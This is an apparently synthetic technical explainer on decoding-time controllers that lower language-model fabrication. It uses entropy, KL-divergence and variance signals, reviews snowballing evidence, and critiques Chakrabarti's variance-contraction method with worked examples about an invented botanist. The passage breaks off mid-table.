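# Decoding-time risk controllers: reducing fabrication by intervening while a language model writes

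## What a decoding-time risk controller does

A decoding-time risk controller is a program that runs alongside a language model as it generates text. At each step, the controller computes a number meant to track the risk of a factual error, and when that number crosses a threshold, it changes the rule for choosing the next words. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Researchers have built these controllers mostly to reduce fabrication. A fabrication here is a factual claim in generated text that a verifier (a person or program checking it against sources) finds unsupported. Many papers call this hallucination.

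### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new distribution. Ordinary decoding never revises a token, so a token that had only a 40% probability when it was drawn stays in the text and affects every later distribution.

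A language model might write this sentence about an invented person: "The botanist Ragna Tveitnes grew up in Bergen, where her father piloted ships, and published her first flora in 1912." In this example, a biographical dictionary places her childhood in Trondheim. After the words "grew up in", the model spreads its probability over five towns, each treated as one token for simplicity.

| Next token | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Stronger model |
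|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Oslo | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Trondheim | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Stavanger | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

Temperature is a number $t$ by which the sampling program divides every logit before converting the logits into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. For example, Bergen's probability of 0.40 becomes 0.56 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.30 at $t = 2$. At $t = 0$, known as greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token.

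*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.8$, Bergen and Oslo reach only 0.70, so it also keeps Trondheim and discards the other two towns. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to cut off the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together carry enough probability to derail a text. The number of tokens kept depends on how the probability is spread. If the model had given one town a probability of 0.96, the method would have kept only that town.

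Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The model's distribution over the five towns has an entropy of 1.39 nats, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five equally likely towns. A distribution with 0.96 on one town and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.22 nats. A controller can compute entropy from the model alone, which takes little compute. But entropy only measures how spread out the probabilities are, so it can be low even when the model puts 0.96 on the wrong town.

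Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. The last column of the table belongs to a stronger reference model run beside the first, which the literature calls an oracle although it is no source of truth. For each token, take the log-probability under the model minus the log-probability under the oracle. This gap is +1.39 for Bergen and −1.54 for Trondheim. The average of the gaps, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the KL divergence:

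$$\mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O) = \sum_x p_M(x)\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_O(x)},$$

here 0.72 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order matters, since weighting by the oracle's probabilities instead gives 0.80. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, relies on the identity that KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p_O$ under the model's probabilities, 2.11 nats in the example, and 2.11 − 1.39 = 0.72. Only the entropy is available without the oracle. The controller in that work acts on the variance of the gaps around their average, which the term decoding risk denotes.

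### Measuring fabrication in long text

The sentence about Tveitnes is neither true nor false as a whole, because it makes several claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found this to be common: ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. They therefore split a response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against a chosen source. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

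$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

and the fabrication rate is what remains, $1 - f(y)$. The invented sentence splits into four facts. If the dictionary confirms that Tveitnes was a botanist and that her first flora appeared in 1912, contradicts Bergen and contains nothing about her father, two of the four are unsupported and the rate is 50%. On real biographies checked by hand against Wikipedia, Min and colleagues measured average scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine to draw on. Those are systems of 2023.

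Hand-checking cost about four dollars per biography, so later work automates it. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a program extracts the claims, retrieves evidence for each one and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the same pattern in several current measures, including SAFE, which uses a language model to search the web for each fact, and VeriScore, which skips claims that can't be verified. Chakrabarti's verifier, the language model Claude with web search, also records which tokens express each claim. The onset is the first token of the first unsupported claim. Marking it lets researchers compare where an error began with where a controller acted.

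An unsupported claim may still be true. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, they found that a Wikipedia sentence contradicted 43% of them. Another 23% were judged wrong because the Wikipedia page did not mention something it should have, such as a film the actor had supposedly appeared in, and 10% were annotator mistakes. The verdict also depends on how widely the verifier searches. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checks each fact against Wikipedia first, searches Google only for the facts Wikipedia doesn't support, and counts a fact as unsupported if neither source supports it.

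Automatic verifiers also make errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a language model with web search to label names, dates and citations. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the model caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If error rates like these are the same for text written with and without a controller, they shrink the measured difference in fabrication rates by about a third but don't reverse it, so the comparison is more reliable than either rate alone.

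The score measures precision but not how much a response tells the reader, so a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. A controller that reduces fabrication must also be judged on how many claims remain in the response.

### The five parts of a controller

Any controller needs a signal to read, a trigger, an offset, a strength and an operation. The Tveitnes sentence can go through all five.

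The signal is a number available at every token. If the controller uses entropy, the signal might stay near 0.2 nats through "grew up in" and jump to 1.39 at the town. Other designs use the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its logits), the disagreement with an oracle, or the surprisal of the drawn token, $-\log p$, which is 0.92 nats for Bergen. Checking each token matters because an average over a paragraph can hide the risk from one wrong date. *TRACE* (2026) found that among answers with similar average risk, those with sharper local spikes were wrong more often.

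The trigger turns the signal into a decision about whether to intervene. With a threshold of 1.2 nats, this controller fires at the town. With a lower threshold, it would also fire where the model is uncertain between two harmless phrasings, and with a higher one, it would miss the town. A controller could instead intervene at every token, without a trigger, but *HALMES* (2026), which studies models that describe images, warns that constant intervention may degrade output that was already correct.

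The offset, written $K$, is the number of tokens between the trigger and the start of the intervention. At $K = 0$, the controller acts on the choice of town. At $K = 1$, "Bergen" is already in the text, and the controller acts on what follows, where the model may add details such as a harbour and a father who piloted ships. A controller that must see its trigger before acting cannot have a negative offset, so Chakrabarti left out the $K = -1$ runs when reporting the best settings.

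A controller's strength is how far it departs from normal decoding. If it narrows the distribution by nucleus sampling, $p = 0.8$ leaves three towns to sample from and $p = 0.5$ leaves two. Chakrabarti expresses strength as a dose, $\rho$, the fraction of decoding risk that remains after the intervention, so a smaller dose means a stronger intervention.

The operation is what the controller does with the distribution. In the example, narrowing the distribution to the top three towns raises the probability of Bergen from 0.40 to 0.47. Narrowing it to two raises Bergen to 0.57 and removes Trondheim, the right answer. When the model's top-ranked option is wrong, removing lower-ranked options makes that error more likely. Narrowing helps when the top-ranked option is right, because it reduces the chance of sampling a wrong option from further down the list.

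Other operations avoid this trap but have drawbacks. A veto blocks one candidate and draws again among the rest, which requires some independent evidence against Bergen. Rescoring is a milder option. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) adds an internal signal, estimated by a small probe, to the score of each candidate token. Steering changes the activations, and therefore the distribution, before a token is drawn. The controller can also stop the response or have the model admit that it does not know where Tveitnes grew up, which prevents the fabrication but loses the rest of the sentence. With rollback, the controller lets the text run on to "piloted ships", deletes everything after "grew up in" and has the model generate again. This gets around the ban on negative offsets, but the model generates some tokens twice, and a reader watching the text appear must either wait for it or see some of it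 deleted.

Chakrabarti's experiment fills all five places. The signal is how much the model underrates the oracle's preferred token, which is 1.54 nats for Trondheim in the table. The trigger is a signal two standard deviations above the model's usual level, which opens a two-token window at the chosen offset. Inside the window, the controller applies the chosen dose by replacing the distribution with one whose gaps vary less but have the same average.

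### Detection, control and training

A detector computes a signal and flags risks without changing the text. *TRACE*, for example, records risk during the original generation but doesn't alter the answer. The main system of Obeso and colleagues is also a detector. It uses a small classifier that reads the model's activations and marks suspect tokens as the model produces them, with almost no extra computation. They also tried letting the system abstain when the classifier signalled danger, which made it a controller.

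Detection papers usually report how well a signal separates supported from unsupported text. A good result doesn't prove that acting on the signal reduces fabrication, because the replacement text may also contain a fabrication. Testing that requires generating responses with the controller and verifying their claims.

Training differs from both because it changes the weights. It takes a lot of computation once and little afterwards, whereas a controller adds some computation to every response and an operator can switch it off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives of language-model training would lead to errors even if the data contained none, so better data would not eliminate the problem. Control during generation could therefore still be useful, although this argument is not evidence that any particular controller works. Most controllers need the model's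 probabilities or activations, which someone using a commercial model through its interface may not have.

### Why the first error matters

Preventing one fabrication may also prevent later ones that build on it, as *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) suggests. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The questions were too hard for a model to work out in the single step before its first word. Yet GPT-3.5 (the ChatGPT model tested) began with Yes or No 98% of the time and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. Their average accuracy was 39.9% and 16.6%, respectively.

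After a wrong first word, the models generated text to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Zhang and colleagues then presented the false claims to the same model in a new session that did not include the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94%. Missing knowledge cannot explain such errors. The likelier cause is the earlier text, since training teaches a model to produce continuations consistent with what precedes them. This tendency of one fabrication to lead to others is called snowballing.

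Error rates stayed about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues did not test nucleus sampling, but argued that it could only make the models more likely to commit to an answer immediately, because it narrows the choice of tokens. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy considerably, but in the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, about 95% of the responses contained a false claim that it could reject when shown the claim separately.

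The questions were built to force a premature answer, and the models are old. Newer work finds related behaviour under other conditions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families still made many errors even when they answered the relevant facts correctly in isolation. *PHRBench* (2026) placed either a true or a false statement in the prompt and compared the answers of 18 models. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statement, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. Eleven of the models corrected the false statement and reached the right answer in fewer than 10% of responses. The falsehood in that test came from the prompt, which is not quite the same as a model continuing from its own falsehood.

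Snowballing makes early tokens the most useful place for a controller to intervene. Keeping "Bergen" out of the text might also keep out the father who piloted ships there. *The Hallucination Snowball* reports a similar effect at a larger scale, in pipelines where several model agents pass text along. Checks between the stages left 16.2% of errors in place, compared with 58.4% when the same tools were applied once at the end. Those checks work on whole messages, so the parallel with single tokens is loose.

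Min and colleagues found that facts later in a generated biography were less often supported, for every model they tested. They suggested that errors may propagate, or that biographies may open with widely reported facts, such as nationality and profession, and move on to obscure ones. A controller that intervenes early could reduce propagated errors but would do very little about errors on obscure facts. Chakrabarti later measured how much more likely a fabrication becomes when the claim just before it was also fabricated.

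## How risk behaves before and after a first fabrication

If one fabrication makes others more likely, a controller needs a signal that stays high after the first. Chakrabarti argues that the model's own entropy is unsuitable because it jumps at the start of a fabrication and falls back within a token. In this account, the disagreement between the model and a stronger oracle lasts several tokens longer and contributes to the next fabrication. The measurements support some parts of this account much better than others.

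### Splitting the gap into bias and risk

In symbols, the gap for a candidate token $x$ is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x).$$

Let $\mu$ be the average gap, which is the KL divergence. The variance is the average squared distance from $\mu$, and multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta] = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] - 2\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \mu^2 = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] - \mu^2.$$

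Since KL divergence equals cross-entropy minus entropy, the average squared gap splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta] = \big[H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)\big]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Chakrabarti calls the first term squared bias and the second decoding risk. In the Tveitnes example, the gaps for the five towns are 1.39, 1.10, −1.54, 0.69 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.72, so the squared bias is 0.52. The decoding risk is 1.01, and the two terms add up to 1.53.

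The model's entropy appears only in the first term. If the oracle's probabilities happened to equal the model's, every gap would be zero and so would the risk, but the entropy would still be 1.39 nats. Entropy therefore cannot determine risk. Chakrabarti concludes that risk "has no model-readable component", which goes slightly too far, because the variance of a difference expands into

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta] = \mathrm{Var}[\log p_M] + \mathrm{Var}[\log p_O] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_M, \log p_O).$$

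The first term, varentropy, contributes 0.35 of the 1.01 in the example. *LogitScope* (2026), a framework for analysing uncertainty token by token, computes varentropy from the model's distribution alone. The other two terms need the oracle.

Chakrabarti also reports that risk makes up more of the total in larger models. Models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family and an oracle with 32 billion parameters (32B) scored the same 58 biographies. Risk and squared bias both shrank as model size increased, but squared bias shrank faster, so risk's share rose from 31% for the 1.7B model to 49% for the 14B model. Some of this rise follows from the algebra. Because the oracle's probabilities sum to 1, the average gap is roughly half the average squared gap when the gaps are small. Halving every gap then cuts the risk to about a quarter and the squared bias to about a sixteenth. Risk's share will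 therefore tend to rise as any model gets closer to its oracle, whatever causes the model's errors.

### What happens at the onset

To measure how these quantities change around a fabrication, Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models answer prompts from LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions covering 401 topics. The verifier marked the onset in each response, and the Qwen3-14B oracle scored the same text token by token. Chakrabarti aligned the responses at their onsets, averaged their scores and fitted a curve that decays exponentially towards a plateau. The half-life is the number of tokens it takes for the curve's height above the plateau to halve.

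The table gives the half-lives in tokens and how far each quantity's plateau lies above its average over the five tokens before the onset.

| Model | Half-life of entropy | Half-life of mean gap | Half-life of standard deviation of gap | Plateau of entropy | Plateau of mean gap | Plateau of standard deviation of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | +45% | +7% | 0% |
| 1.7B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 | +38% | +28% | +6% |
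| 4B | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | +26% | +40% | +5% |
| 8B | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | +11% | +31% | +9% |

All three quantities rise together at the onset, and entropy falls back first. In Qwen3-8B, entropy rises from 0.57 to 1.39 nats and settles at 0.63, while the standard deviation of the gap rises from 0.75 to 1.51 and settles more slowly, at 0.82. According to Chakrabarti's abstract, risk stays elevated up to 23 times as long as entropy. That figure comes from the 8B model, and the ratio is about five to seven in the other three.

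Other researchers have found the same brief spike in entropy. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of 1,136 fabricated passages. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied text from Llama-2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked fabricated passages. They measured how well entropy distinguishes fabricated tokens from ordinary ones using AUROC, the probability that a random fabricated token scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a fabricated passage, though this varied a lot between responses, and barely above 0.5 for later tokens. In models that reason about images, *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found that entropy jumped by an average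 of 0.245 at the onset, compared with 0.012 at random positions in correct responses, then dropped sharply one token later. Random positions are a weak control, since the first word of a true claim may also be hard to predict.

The evidence that risk stays high is weaker. The standard deviation of the gap settles only 0 to 9% above its earlier level, while entropy settles 11 to 45% above. Chakrabarti points out that risk has the highest plateau of the three quantities, but it was also the highest before the onset.

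A half-life of three to five tokens is also short compared with the distance between claims. Chakrabarti's 256-token responses contain about eight claims, so claims begin roughly 30 tokens apart. With a half-life of 4.4 tokens, only about 1% of the excess risk remains after 30 tokens. Some claims are much closer together, and lingering risk from one could raise the risk in the next, but at the average spacing something else would have to keep the risk elevated.

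One complication favours Chakrabarti. In the intervention runs, the model and the oracle diverged most sharply several tokens before the onset the verifier marked. The five tokens before the onset may therefore already include some of the rise, which would make the plateau look closer to normal than it is. The early divergence also means that a controller that waits for the first word of an unsupported claim would often act too late.

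The results depend somewhat on the oracle. With a 32B Qwen3 oracle and a new set of responses, the mean gap over the ten tokens after the onset was 1.5 to 1.9 times its earlier level, and entropy was 1.2 to 1.3 times. Chakrabarti also tried DeepSeek-V3, a 671B model from another family. Its tokenizer differs from Qwen3's, so its probabilities had to be mapped onto Qwen3's vocabulary, which added noise. Averaged over the four models, entropy had a half-life of 0.4 tokens, the mean gap 1.7 and the standard deviation 1.5. Entropy still faded first, but risk no longer outlasted the mean gap, and both half-lives were much shorter than with the 14B oracle. Chakrabarti points to risk's higher plateau to preserve the ordering, but with this oracle, too, risk was already higher than the mean gap before the onset.

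### From one fabrication to the next

According to Chakrabarti, snowballing happens because drawing a token converts risk into bias. Before the draw, the model's probabilities for several towns differ from the oracle's by varying amounts. Once "Bergen" is in the text, its gap of +1.39 is fixed, and every later token follows from a premise to which the oracle assigns a low probability.

The test compares neighbouring claims. With $U$ for an unsupported claim and $S$ for a supported one, the relative risk is

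$$RR = \frac{P(U_{j+1}\mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1}\mid S_j)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the previous claim makes no difference. Hard topics inflate the ratio, because a response in which every claim is unsupported contributes only pairs of unsupported claims. Chakrabarti therefore also calculated the ratio from mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) | Ratio, mixed responses | Ratio, all responses |
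|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The ratio rises steadily with model size, and every confidence interval excludes 1. But the smallest model could not have reached 1.71, because 74% of its claims are unsupported even after a supported one, which caps its ratio at 1.35. An unsupported claim raises the chance of another by 6 percentage points at 0.6B and by 20 or 21 points in the three larger models. The odds ratio, which has no such cap, is 1.4 at 0.6B and between 2.3 and 2.5 in the others. Snowballing therefore looks weaker in the smallest model and about equally strong in the rest.

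The clustering also persists under greedy decoding. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio was 1.43 at 0.6B, 2.14 at 4B, 1.66 at 8B and 1.79 at 14B. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain why fabrications cluster. If a wrong token causes later ones, it does so whether the decoder sampled it or picked it as the top-ranked token.

Shared difficulty could still explain much of the clustering, even in mixed responses. Statisticians distinguish state dependence, where one outcome influences the next, from persistence that only reflects unobserved differences between cases. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that leaving such differences out of a model can make them look like state dependence. Suppose every response has eight claims and no claim influences another. In half the responses, each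 claim has an 80% chance of being unsupported, and in the other half, a 20% chance. Among the mixed responses, the ratio is still 1.6.

That is a realistic amount of variation. Chakrabarti's own statistical fit to the LongFact++ responses gave a standard deviation between responses of 1.2 to 1.4 in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) for these four models, and the invented example has 1.39. The comparison shows that the mixed-response control cannot establish snowballing. It doesn't show that snowballing is absent, because real snowballing would also widen this spread. Difficulty can also change within a response. If a biography covers a well-documented career and then an obscure childhood, its errors will cluster even if none of them caused another.

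*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* used two tests that address some of these problems, both on biographies by GPT-4o. The first measured how errors correlate within each response, relative to that response's own error rate. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart. In the second, the researchers planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, and had the model continue. The share of supported facts fell slightly in the second sentence, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and rose slightly over all later sentences, from 90.8% to 91.2%. But a wrong birth date gives the model little to elaborate on, so this test could miss the effect of errors that lead to further detail, such as an invented childhood in Bergen.

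The researchers attributed the decline in accuracy over a response to "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses up the facts it can produce most reliably. In their experiments, 400 words on two aspects of a person's life were 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate than 400 words on one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that accuracy was lower both after consecutive errors and for facts that the prompt requested later.

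Stronger evidence that errors cause further errors comes from a task other than factual writing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum over many turns, then replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones at a chosen rate. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. The researchers scored each step by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old error did not automatically make the next step wrong. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before answering. Chakrabarti ran every model without thinking, so the snowballing ratios may not carry over to models that reason first.

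*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares correct and fabricated outputs to the same prompt to avoid differences in topic. The outputs diverged at the first generated token. Copying internal activations from a fabricated run into a correct one corrupted the output in 87.5% of cases, but copying them in the other direction corrected the output in only 33.3%, compared with 10.4 to 12.5% in the controls. Corrections worked better when the copying continued over more tokens. This suggests that a controller can prevent a wrong start more easily than correct it, and that a single brief correction may not be enough.

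### Do larger models get worse faster?

Researchers knew before Chakrabarti's work that accuracy tends to decline over the course of a response. *Know When To Stop* (2024), for instance, found that several LLaMA2 models tended to write correct facts first and incorrect ones later. Chakrabarti, whose preprint opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable," also claims that this decline grows with model size.

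The claim rests on relative decay, which is the rise in the fabrication rate from the start of a response to its end, divided by the rate at the start. On biographies, Chakrabarti's main fit puts it at 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B, a 39-fold difference. A simpler straight-line fit to the same biographies shows where much of that comes from:

| Model | Fabrication rate at start | Rise by the end, in points | Relative decay |
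|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.4% | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| 1.7B | 82.5% | 7.1 | 8.6% |
| 4B | 56.6% | 24.3 | 42.9% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 17.7 | 43.5% |
| 14B | 21.7% | 15.2 | 70.2% |
| 32B | 20.3% | 22.3 | 110.1% |

The two smallest models have little room to get worse. From 4B upwards, the unsupported rate rises by 15 to 24 points with no clear trend across sizes, while the starting rate falls by almost two-thirds. Relative decay grows mainly because it is divided by this smaller starting rate. The 32B model ends its biographies at about 43% unsupported, well below the 4B model's 57% at the start. On LongFact++, the slope in log-odds is also roughly level from 4B to 32B, at 1.00, 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14. The data support the narrower claim that larger models fabricate less at the start but still get worse as they write.

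Studies disagree on whether larger models are less affected by errors in their context. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were just as susceptible to past errors as smaller ones when they answered without thinking. In *PHRBench*, the 72B version of Qwen2.5 lost 8.0% accuracy to a false statement in the prompt, twice as much as the 1.5B version. But *Contextual Drag* (2026), which gave reasoning models failed solutions, found the largest losses in smaller open-weight models and lower losses in frontier models. These results may differ because the effect of size depends on the kind of error. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that as models grew, false but coherent passages in the context influenced their predictions less, while random tokens influenced them more.

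### The precarious state

If risk links one fabrication to the next, it should be high in the text between them. To check this, Chakrabarti fitted a model that sorts tokens into three states according to their mean gap, entropy and risk. All three measures are low in the "grounded" state and high in the "diverged" state. In the "precarious" state, the mean gap and entropy are low but risk is high.

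The combination is possible because a few unlikely tokens can produce most of the variance. Suppose the model and the oracle both give Bergen a probability of 0.96. The model gives the other four towns 0.01 each, while the oracle gives Trondheim 0.0397 and the other three 0.0001 each. The entropy is 0.22 nats and the mean gap is 0.12, yet the standard deviation of the gap is 0.80, about the usual level for Qwen3-8B before an onset. Nearly all of the variance comes from the last three towns, which the model would choose only 3% of the time in total, so high risk at a single token doesn't mean that an error is likely there.

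Chakrabarti looked at the tokens between an unsupported claim and the next claim when the two were at most ten tokens apart. In Qwen3-14B, 40% of these tokens were in the precarious state when the next claim was also unsupported, compared with 23% when it was supported. This is the "+69%" in the abstract, and it is based on 178 pairs of claims. The difference was much smaller in the other models, at 44% and 38% for Qwen3-8B, 38% and 36% for Qwen3-4B, and 21% and 19% for Ai2's OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen3-1.7B it was reversed, at 45% and 47%. Chakrabarti describes an effect that emerges with scale, but most of the trend comes from Qwen3-14B.

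A separate fit that used only the gap on the tokens the models wrote gave steadier results. Its most extreme state, with a high average gap and high variance, covered 42 to 46% of the tokens in unsupported claims and 25 to 27% of those in supported ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for models from 0.6B to 8B. The gap therefore carries some information about fabrication at every size tested. These results don't establish whether risk causes fabrications. To test that, Chakrabarti relies on an intervention that reduces the variance directly.

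### What a model's own signals may miss

Semantic entropy is a popular way to detect fabrications without an oracle. A program samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. This assumes that a model's fabrications vary from one sample to the next. Chakrabarti adapted the method to single claims by using a language-inference program to classify each of 25 other responses to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The score was the entropy of the proportions of responses in the three categories.

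The score was 28 to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first one in a run. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later fabrications were almost four times as common as first ones (10,900 against 2,858 across the four models). Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that detectors based on the model's own probabilities become worse at catching fabrications once a run has begun.

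A simpler explanation is that later claims may score low because they are more obscure, even if the model has no confidence in them. The 25 responses are fresh answers to the prompt, not continuations of the text that contains the first fabrication. If one biography names the ship that Tveitnes's father piloted, most of the others will not mention a ship and will count as neutral. When 24 responses are neutral and one supports the claim, the score is 0.17 nats, almost exactly the average for Qwen3-8B's later fabrications. Chakrabarti also compares unsupported claims only with each other. A detector has to separate them from supported claims, and it could still do so if supported claims' scores fell by as much.

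Detectors that rely on repeated sampling have a related weakness, because they can miss errors that a model repeats when sampled again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors were about as common, or slightly more common, in larger models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, while errors that vary between samples declined sharply.

Risk may still be detectable from inside the model. The decomposition proves that the exact risk cannot be computed from the output probabilities alone, because the same probabilities can occur with different oracles. But a signal can correlate with risk across real text, as entropy does at the onset. The model's activations also contain information that its output probabilities leave out. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to estimate whether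 the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The estimated state changed with each step and, once established, influenced later steps. Such a probe might therefore detect persistent reasoning errors that entropy misses, without a second model.

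## Variance contraction: how the controller works

Chakrabarti's controller acts only after the model has computed the next-token distribution and before the sampling program draws a token. It reduces the variance of the gap but leaves the average unchanged, so a smaller average gap cannot explain any drop in fabrications. The experiment covered six models: Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, with Qwen3-32B as the oracle; OLMo-3-7B, with a 32B OLMo model; and Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, with Llama-3.1-8B.

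### The trigger

At each position, the model and the oracle process the same text and each assigns a probability to every candidate token. Both come from the same family and share a vocabulary, so the controller can subtract their log-probabilities token by token. If $x^*$ is the oracle's most probable token, the trigger value is

$$s = \log p_O(x^*) - \log p_M(x^*),$$

which is the gap at $x^*$ with its sign reversed. A value of 1.10 means that the model gives this token a third of the probability that the oracle does.

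Chakrabarti used the oracle's top token for the signal, rather than the largest gap at the position, because tokens that the sampling program will almost never draw could otherwise dominate it. For example, a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the model and 0.000000001 under the oracle has a gap of 11.5.

The controller fires when $s$ is at least two standard deviations above the model's mean for $s$, so the same rule applies to small and large models. If $s$ had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold would be 1.0. With the best settings, the controller fired on about 16 of 256 tokens for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and on about 48 for Llama-3.2-1B.

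The formula for $s$ can give negative values, although Chakrabarti states that $s$ is never negative. This happens whenever the model gives the oracle's top token a higher probability than the oracle does. For example, if the oracle gives that token a probability of 0.60 and the model gives it 0.90, then $s$ is −0.41. Negative values never trigger the controller, but they affect the mean and standard deviation and therefore the threshold.

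A high value of $s$ is also limited evidence of an error, because $s$ depends only on the ratio of the oracle's probability to the model's. An oracle probability of 0.20 and a model probability of 0.02 give 2.30 even though the oracle is not confident, so Chakrabarti's description of a high value as "oracle confident about a token the model misses" does not always hold. The two models may also differ over wording, for example when one would start the sentence with "She" and the other with "Tveitnes". Squared bias peaks sharply at the trigger partly because the trigger selects positions where the models disagree. Chakrabarti acknowledges this but did not compare the peak with one from shuffled triggers.

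The two-token window then starts $K$ positions after the trigger. At $K = 0$, it covers the triggering position and the next one. The controller recomputes the gaps at each position where it acts, so in a later window it may contract a distribution very different from the one that triggered it.

### The contraction formula

Inside the window, the controller replaces the model's distribution with

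$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)\big).$$

The formula starts from the model's own probabilities, and $\propto$ means that the controller rescales the results to sum to 1. The squared term lowers a candidate's probability more the further its gap is from the average gap $\mu$, and $\lambda$ sets how steeply. This penalty alone usually moves the average, so the $\nu$ term moves it back. A positive $\nu$ favours candidates with larger gaps, which the model rates higher than the oracle does, and a negative $\nu$ favours candidates with smaller gaps.

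Completing the square shows that the formula multiplies each candidate's probability by the height of a bell curve at that candidate's gap. The curve has its centre at $\mu + \nu/(2\lambda)$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$. This shifts probability from candidates in either tail to those with gaps near the centre.

Suppose the invented biography continues "She later taught in" and the model has four candidates for what comes next. The last two columns show the distribution after contraction at a dose of $\rho = 0.5$ and, for later comparison, after lowering the temperature to 0.4.

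| City | Model | Oracle | Gap | Contraction | Temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
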